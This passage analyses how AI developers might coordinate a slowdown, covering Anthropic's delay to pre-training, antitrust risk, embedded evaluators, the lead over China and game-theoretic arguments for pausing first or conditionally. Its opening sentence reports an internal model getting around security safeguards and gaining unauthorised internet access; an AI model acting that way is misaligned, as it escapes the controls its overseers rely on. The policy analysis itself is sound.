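Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A company might do that for its own protection even if it expected every rival to race, so the delay is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down to help keep developers at a common pace.

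This conduct does not establish what the leaders want, because the companies would have had reason to release new models in November either in a prisoner's dilemma or in a stag hunt where they doubted one another.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of its own, which it described as proactive and not a response to any security incident. News reports differed on what it was delaying. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Lotz reported instead that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Lotz's account is supported by the passages from Amodei's new essay that Landymore (2026) quotes in *Sam Altman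 Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training in November and moved the start back by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the delay may grow longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The delay is harder to dismiss than an endorsement on social media, because a company cannot easily make up six lost weeks. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as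 Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic's shares opened about 7 per cent higher, which suggests that investors did not mind, but a single morning's trading can have many causes.

Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this a first small step and suggested that the law should make companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they let a much stronger model help build its successor.

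Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. To estimate the total delay, he supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days come to 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. These totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

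OpenAI responded within hours with an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. In the essay, he and Brockman also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In the following days, no rival appears to have announced a delay to match Anthropic's.

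### What the developers know about each other

By the end of November, it was common knowledge among the leading developers, or very nearly so, that their leaders had said they wanted a slower pace. The leaders had said so publicly and in reply to one another, and newspapers around the world had reported it. In Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt experiments, exchanging announcements was usually enough for players to coordinate. But those players announced one of two actions that both understood, while a developer that says it will pace frontier development has not specified what it will do.

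Amodei and Altman seem to mean different things by slowing down. Amodei wrote in September that pacing means only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Altman's limit is a ceiling on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so a company could obey it while racing towards it. Anthropic could likewise keep its 14-day wait while making each new model a larger advance than the last.

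If OpenAI wanted to match Anthropic exactly, it would face the same problem as Schelling's couple in the department store. It would have to decide whether to copy the six-week delay, the waiting period or the transfer of staff, and whether its own delay in September already counted. If it chose one and Anthropic had hoped for another, each might conclude that the other was not cooperating.

Compliance is just as unclear. Rivals can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts training one or what it uses the model for internally. None of the four companies has said publicly what it would do if another returned to full speed. Skyrms's Trigger players knew what they would lose by defecting. A developer that doesn't know whether its rivals would notice cheating, or how they would respond, has less to fear from cheating and less reason to trust that others won't cheat.

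### Public statements as evidence of a conspiracy

Companies could remove much of this doubt by writing out who will do what, but American antitrust law makes that legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A coordinated pause is in form an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

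Felstead shows how the risk varies with the design. He starts from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the developers have dealt with the danger.

| Form of pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
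| **Each developer decides alone, under public pressure** | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses** | Moderate, because one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| **Developers sign an agreement with one another** | High, because a court may condemn it outright |
| **A statute obliges developers to stop** | Small, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

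Firm commitments, duties to notify, inspections and consequences for defectors would make a pause work by giving each developer confidence in the others. Felstead points out that these features would also prove an agreement existed, which a prosecutor could use as evidence.

A safety defense might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient towards AI, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation, damages of three times the proven loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government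 does not.

On 18 September, less than three months after Felstead's warning, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* takes all its facts from press reports and executives' public statements, because the alleged agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and it doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

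The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the endorsements as acceptance. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs argue that no waiver exists and that his remark shows the companies knew they were coordinating. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, which the plaintiffs present as proof of intent. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

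The plaintiffs have a difficult case on the public statements alone. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct is not enough without some sign of an actual agreement, and saying "Dario is right" is far from committing to restrict output. Lehane's confirmation may be more damaging to the defendants, though much depends on whether those weeks of work concerned safety practices or speed. The companies' later conduct is embarrassing after their calls for a slowdown, but it may help them in court against the accusation that they carried one out. Three of the four defendants released new models in November, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

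Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from speaking plainly. The more exactly a company says what it would do if its rivals did the same, the more its statement reads like an offer. This may help explain why Anthropic has presented its delay and waiting period as voluntary steps it took alone, and why the companies have been so vague about what slowing down means, though vagueness also suits a company that would rather not slow down.

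### The case against an antitrust exemption

Felstead opposes a general exemption from competition law for safety agreements, because courts have good reason to distrust agreements between competitors and the AI industry is already highly concentrated. If companies could lawfully meet to decide how fast to improve their products, they could use the same meetings to protect their profits. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a delay was for safety or let every company sell an old model for longer. Karpf's doubts about letting the industry police itself also count against a general exemption.

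Felstead prefers a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop it from becoming cover for collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies could say when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason, but their guidance would not bind the states or private plaintiffs such as the four consumers. An act of Congress requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability would solve the problem more cleanly, though Felstead thought in June that this was the least likely option in the near term.

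Amodei's position is fairly close to this. In September he asked for a narrow waiver, and his November essay proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit. If a law set the speed, companies would not have to agree on one. They would also need less trust in each other, because each could rely on the penalty to deter the others.

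### What evaluators can see, and what they can tell

A law or an agreement would still need someone to check that companies complied. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Altman called the plan a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, while Mowshowitz described OpenAI's evaluators in November as only "somewhat embedded".

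Evaluators working inside a company could discover a secret training run long before the model's release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, pacing can sometimes last only if a firm cannot hide its progress for long. In the race game with a one in four chance of catastrophe, a developer should hold back only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will too. Suppose it starts out thinking that the rival is equally likely to hold back or to cheat, and that the evaluators never accuse an honest company. A clean report then makes it sure enough to hold back only if the evaluators catch more than two thirds of cheats. If they catch 40 per cent, a clean report raises the developer's confidence to 62.5 per cent, and it still races. If they catch 80 per cent, its confidence rises to 83 per cent and it can hold back.

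Confidentiality can limit what an outside assessor makes public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the text and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of important evidence that it could not discuss.

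Rivals therefore have to trust METR on much of it. The facts that would best convince them, such as how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and by what methods, would also help them catch up. Disclosure could also lead close rivals to take more risks, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

An evaluator that everyone trusts can get around this by announcing only its verdict, much as the mediator did in the electronic mail game. If it announced publicly that each company had kept to the agreed limit, compliance could come close to being common knowledge while the evidence stayed secret. This depends heavily on the evaluator's reputation. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for its work, but they give it access and computing credits, and Anthropic invited it in.

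The verdict would also have to be about something an outsider can check. An evaluator can find out whether Anthropic began pre-training before January, or used a new model for research within 14 days. The overall rate of progress is much harder to judge. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite uncertain how to interpret it. An agreement on dates and waiting periods would be easier to verify than one on speed, but developers could more easily follow its terms and still race.

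### The lead over China

The companies' most frequent objection to slowing down is about developers who have not offered to do the same. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can slow down by no more than the lead American companies have over authoritarian states, mainly China. If they slow down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects that keep going will pull ahead and create a serious security risk.

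On this view, a lead allows the same total delay however much the leader slows down. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the Americans go at half speed, the Chinese catch up after 16 months. By then the Americans have made eight months of normal progress, so they have gained eight months for safety work. If the Americans go at three-quarters speed, the Chinese catch up after 32 months, and the Americans again gain eight months. A six-week delay would use up nearly a fifth of those eight months if it set back all American progress by six weeks.

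The calculation assumes that Chinese developers advance at the same speed whatever American developers do. If they learn partly from American models and publications, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the allowance would be larger. Export controls on advanced chips could also increase the allowance, and Amodei wants to keep those controls while the United States seeks cooperation with China on safety. But the controls may make that cooperation harder if Salib is right that China will reject a deal that keeps it in second place.

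Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the allowance is far too small. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and criticises Amodei for saying so little about one in November.

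In September, Amodei had ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The White House has since taken a smaller step by arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei argues that a country gives up little advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Satellites could count missiles, but the speed of AI development is harder to measure. Even with 11 weeks of internal data from a company that had invited it in, METR could only estimate how fast that company was progressing.

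## Should an AI developer stop first, or promise to stop if others do?

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. A developer that wants a slower race could instead stop first and see whether others follow. But Anthropic warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

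In the autumn this question divided people who mostly agree that the race is dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument with an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA is his label for a view he sums up as "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". On this view, companies that worry about losing control of AI should stop regardless of what they expect their rivals to do, their worried employees should quit, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others don't. Alexander objects that this view includes no plan for what happens if the race continues.

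Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander calls working for a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so he wants to keep Plan C viable. In Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies first widen their lead over the rest. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up. A careful company that stops developing AI now would have no lead to use.

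### Whether the careful company is part of the danger

In a reply to Buterin that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says he would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. Failing that, he would like the most safety-minded companies to work one out among themselves. If both efforts fail, he does not think the better side should surrender. He would welcome a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons, for example, but would not want one country to scrap its own while its enemies kept theirs.

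Pace offers a different comparison, in which the government of Mexico learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A group of citizens then arms to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. If the government stops the cartels, should it reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too?

Pace wants to add a possibility that Alexander's comparison leaves out, that the careful side's own project destroys everyone. But Pace puts his reader in the position of a government that can stop both sides, which no AI developer can do. Neither comparison includes a side that pauses to see what the other does.

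Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to act in ways that would be good if everyone acted that way. He thinks Plan C fails this test, because any group that believes it is the good side can use the same reasoning to speed up. In the race game from earlier, two developers that each trust only themselves get 4 each when they could have had 10 each. Plan C includes a joint pause, but the companies would have to agree on it just when a lead was most valuable.

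The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander, arguing that precautions take money and time, which a company can spare only if it is ahead. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) Mowshowitz grants that Plan A may well fail and that extreme forms of SURA could harm Plan C, but he expects reasonable forms to help both plans, partly because people who resign from a major laboratory and raise the alarm get attention. Amodei's September essay followed such a resignation, but that alone doesn't show that the resignation prompted it.

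### What a first mover needs

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) objects that Alexander attacks a weak version of stopping alone. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if the pause does not lead others to pause. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than writing a definition for the whole industry.

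In the race game, a developer that can resume racing needs less confidence that its rival will follow when it stops first. Two developers get 10 each if both hold back and 4 each if both race, and one that holds back alone gets 1. Suppose both are racing and one stops for good. If the rival follows with probability *q*, the first developer expects 10*q* + (1 − *q*), compared with 4 if it had kept racing, so stopping is worthwhile if *q* is above 1/3. If the developer can resume when the rival doesn't follow, and still end up with 3, it expects 10*q* + 3(1 − *q*), and *q* only has to be above 1/7.

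Both figures are lower than the one-half that a developer needed when the two chose at the same time and a lone racer got 7. When they choose at the same time, a developer that stops may be giving up a chance to race alone. If it instead stops where its rival can see it, and the rival would otherwise have kept racing, it gives up only the payoff of 4.

The right to resume also affects *q*. Suppose a lone racer gets 12, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the first developer stops for good, its rival prefers 12 to 10 and keeps racing, so Alexander's objection holds. Now suppose that payoffs build up evenly over the race and that the first developer will resume after a third of it. The rival then gets 12 for a third of the race and 4 for the rest, an average of about 6.7. It does better by following and getting 10, as long as it believes that the first developer really would resume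 and would do so again if it cheated. (On the same assumption, the first developer gets 1 for a third of the race and 4 for the rest if nobody follows, which averages 3.)

This argument fails if the rival can win the race during the pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On that estimate, a company might recover from a pause of a few weeks but could lose its place near the front if it paused for six months.

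It may also be hard to start again. The forum user wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would break the flow of investment AI progress depends on, and that restarting would be difficult. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about a technology they want. Both are discussing a pause that other developers join. If one company stops and nobody follows, its rivals keep the investment flowing, and the company has to worry that its own investors and researchers have gone to them.

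Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a recent example of restraint by one company, but it does not test Irving's proposal, because Anthropic did not make the length of the delay depend on what its rivals did. The delay is closer to what Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls "burning a lead", in which a company slows down only for as long as it can without falling behind. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, contrasts this with "dropping out of the race", in which a company accepts that it will fall behind. He notes that a short lead gives a company little time, and that the developers still in the race remain dangerous after one drops out.

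### More rivals, and slow news about them

With several rivals, a first mover needs more confidence in each. Suppose the better outcome requires all of them to follow and they decide independently. If payoffs build up evenly, the requirements are:

| How long the developer stops if the others don't all follow | Its payoff in that case | Chance needed that a single rival follows | Chance needed for each of three rivals |
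|---|---|---|---|
| **For good** | 1 | More than 33% | More than 69% |
| **Half of the race** | 2.5 | More than 20% | More than 58% |
| **A third of the race** | 3 | More than 14% | More than 52% |
| **A tenth of the race** | 3.7 | More than 5% | More than 36% |

Real rivals watch each other, so the first to follow might bring the rest along, or one refusal might persuade them all to keep going. The table also shows that a developer loses more from a failed attempt the longer it takes to learn that its rivals haven't stopped. They hear its announcement at once, but it may need months to find out whether they have really stopped training.

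Lifland proposes a similar sequence for the United States. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the country was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the country could without losing. Lifland also quotes Amodei's reason for refusing to pause. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

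### What stopping first does to everyone else

These thresholds count only the developer's own payoffs, although a catastrophe would also harm people who have no say in the race. An example from Carlsmith allows a rough calculation of what would be best for them. He supposes that the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its competitor does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose the first country would win if it kept racing, so the risk from racing is 50 per cent. If it stops for good, the risk is 10 per cent if the competitor also stops and 60 per cent if it doesn't. Stopping therefore reduces the risk if the competitor is more than 20 per cent likely to stop too.

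Now suppose the first country is much safer, with a risk of only 10 per cent if it wins, and the risk is 5 per cent if neither country rushes. Stopping then reduces the risk only if the competitor is more than 91 per cent likely to follow. Alexander's position is therefore strong only if careful companies are far safer than the rest. Carlsmith chose his numbers only for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Companies also have a motive to overestimate how much safer they are.

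According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks that SURA makes sense only for people who accept some mix of four claims: that attempts to align AI will probably fail, at least under race conditions; that racing to superintelligence is wrong whatever its consequences; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help raise awareness. If the first claim is true, a careful company is nearly as dangerous as its rivals, and stopping first can reduce the risk even if few are likely to follow. Mowshowitz is unsure about the first claim. He also replies that SURA could be a good idea even if all four claims were false, because there may be other reasons for it.

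### Why a conditional promise is harder than it looks

Irving disputes the idea that promising to stop if others do is less demanding than stopping first, because the company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. For example, if a rival postponed one training run and moved some staff to safety but kept releasing models, it would be unclear whether it had stopped. Two companies could also each promise to stop once the other had stopped, and then race indefinitely without either breaking its promise.

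Under Irving's pause, a company still has to judge the same ambiguous evidence when it decides whether to resume. But it can stay paused until it is fairly sure its rivals aren't following, whereas a company that has made a conditional promise keeps racing while it is unsure. A rival could exploit the pause by pretending to cooperate while it catches up.

An assurance contract keeps developers from waiting endlessly for each other to stop, because it takes effect once a set number have signed, before any of them has stopped. Developers can also avoid the wait by tying their promise to something other than their rivals' behaviour.

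### Pausing when a model fails a test

Alaga and Schuett proposed such a trigger in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), and Felstead used their scheme to compare antitrust risks. If one model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, every developer would pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and stop publishing related research. Work would resume only after the developer had analysed the danger and met a safety threshold, perhaps a stricter one than the test that set off the pause.

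The proposal has four versions, which differ in who has to be trusted:

| Version | Who alerts the other developers | Who checks that they pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| **Agreement between developers** | The developer whose model failed | The other developers | The developers together |
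| **Shared auditor** | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| **Legal requirement** | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett found the shared auditor particularly promising. Each developer needs to know that the others have signed similar contracts and that the auditor will report honestly. Developers do not have to interpret their rivals' intentions, so the scheme avoids much of Irving's difficulty. The auditor must still decide what counts as a failure. Alaga and Schuett called this threshold one of the hardest parts of their proposal and did not suggest where to set it. They also left open which models count as similar.

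According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Under the 2023 scheme, an auditor would also have had to decide which of Google's and Anthropic's models were similar enough to OpenAI's that work on them should stop too. Those companies might well have argued that the fault was OpenAI's alone. A company that was behind might also welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, which Alaga and Schuett saw as a danger if developers could choose different auditors.

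### A walkout by researchers

Researchers could also make a conditional promise without their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes a pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier laboratory sign. The post suggests seven laboratories, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Signers could take leave or work only on safety. The idea came partly from biologists who halted their own work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

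A secure website would count the signatures and publish a total for each laboratory without naming the laboratory. It would keep the signers' names secret until the pledge took effect. The condition is therefore much clearer than "if our rivals slow down", and anyone can see how close it is to being met. But signers have to trust the count, because a false one could lead a few researchers to walk out without the others. The post offers no way to check where people work without the risk of alerting their employers.

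Because every laboratory has to reach *N*, the most reluctant one decides the outcome, as the most cautious student did in Van Huyck and colleagues' large groups. If each of the seven had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching *N*, the chance of all seven reaching it would be 21 per cent. A low *N* would make success more likely, but a laboratory could easily carry on without a handful of its staff. Leaving out the Chinese laboratories would also improve the odds, though some Western researchers might then refuse to sign.

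Even after the website published the names, each signer would have to believe that the others would walk out. Signers would have good reason to hesitate, since they could lose their jobs. Those in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. The pledge may also lose force over time. One reader objected that progress might depend more on the bulk of resources than on researchers, and the post's author agreed that researchers' chance to have a major impact may be closing.
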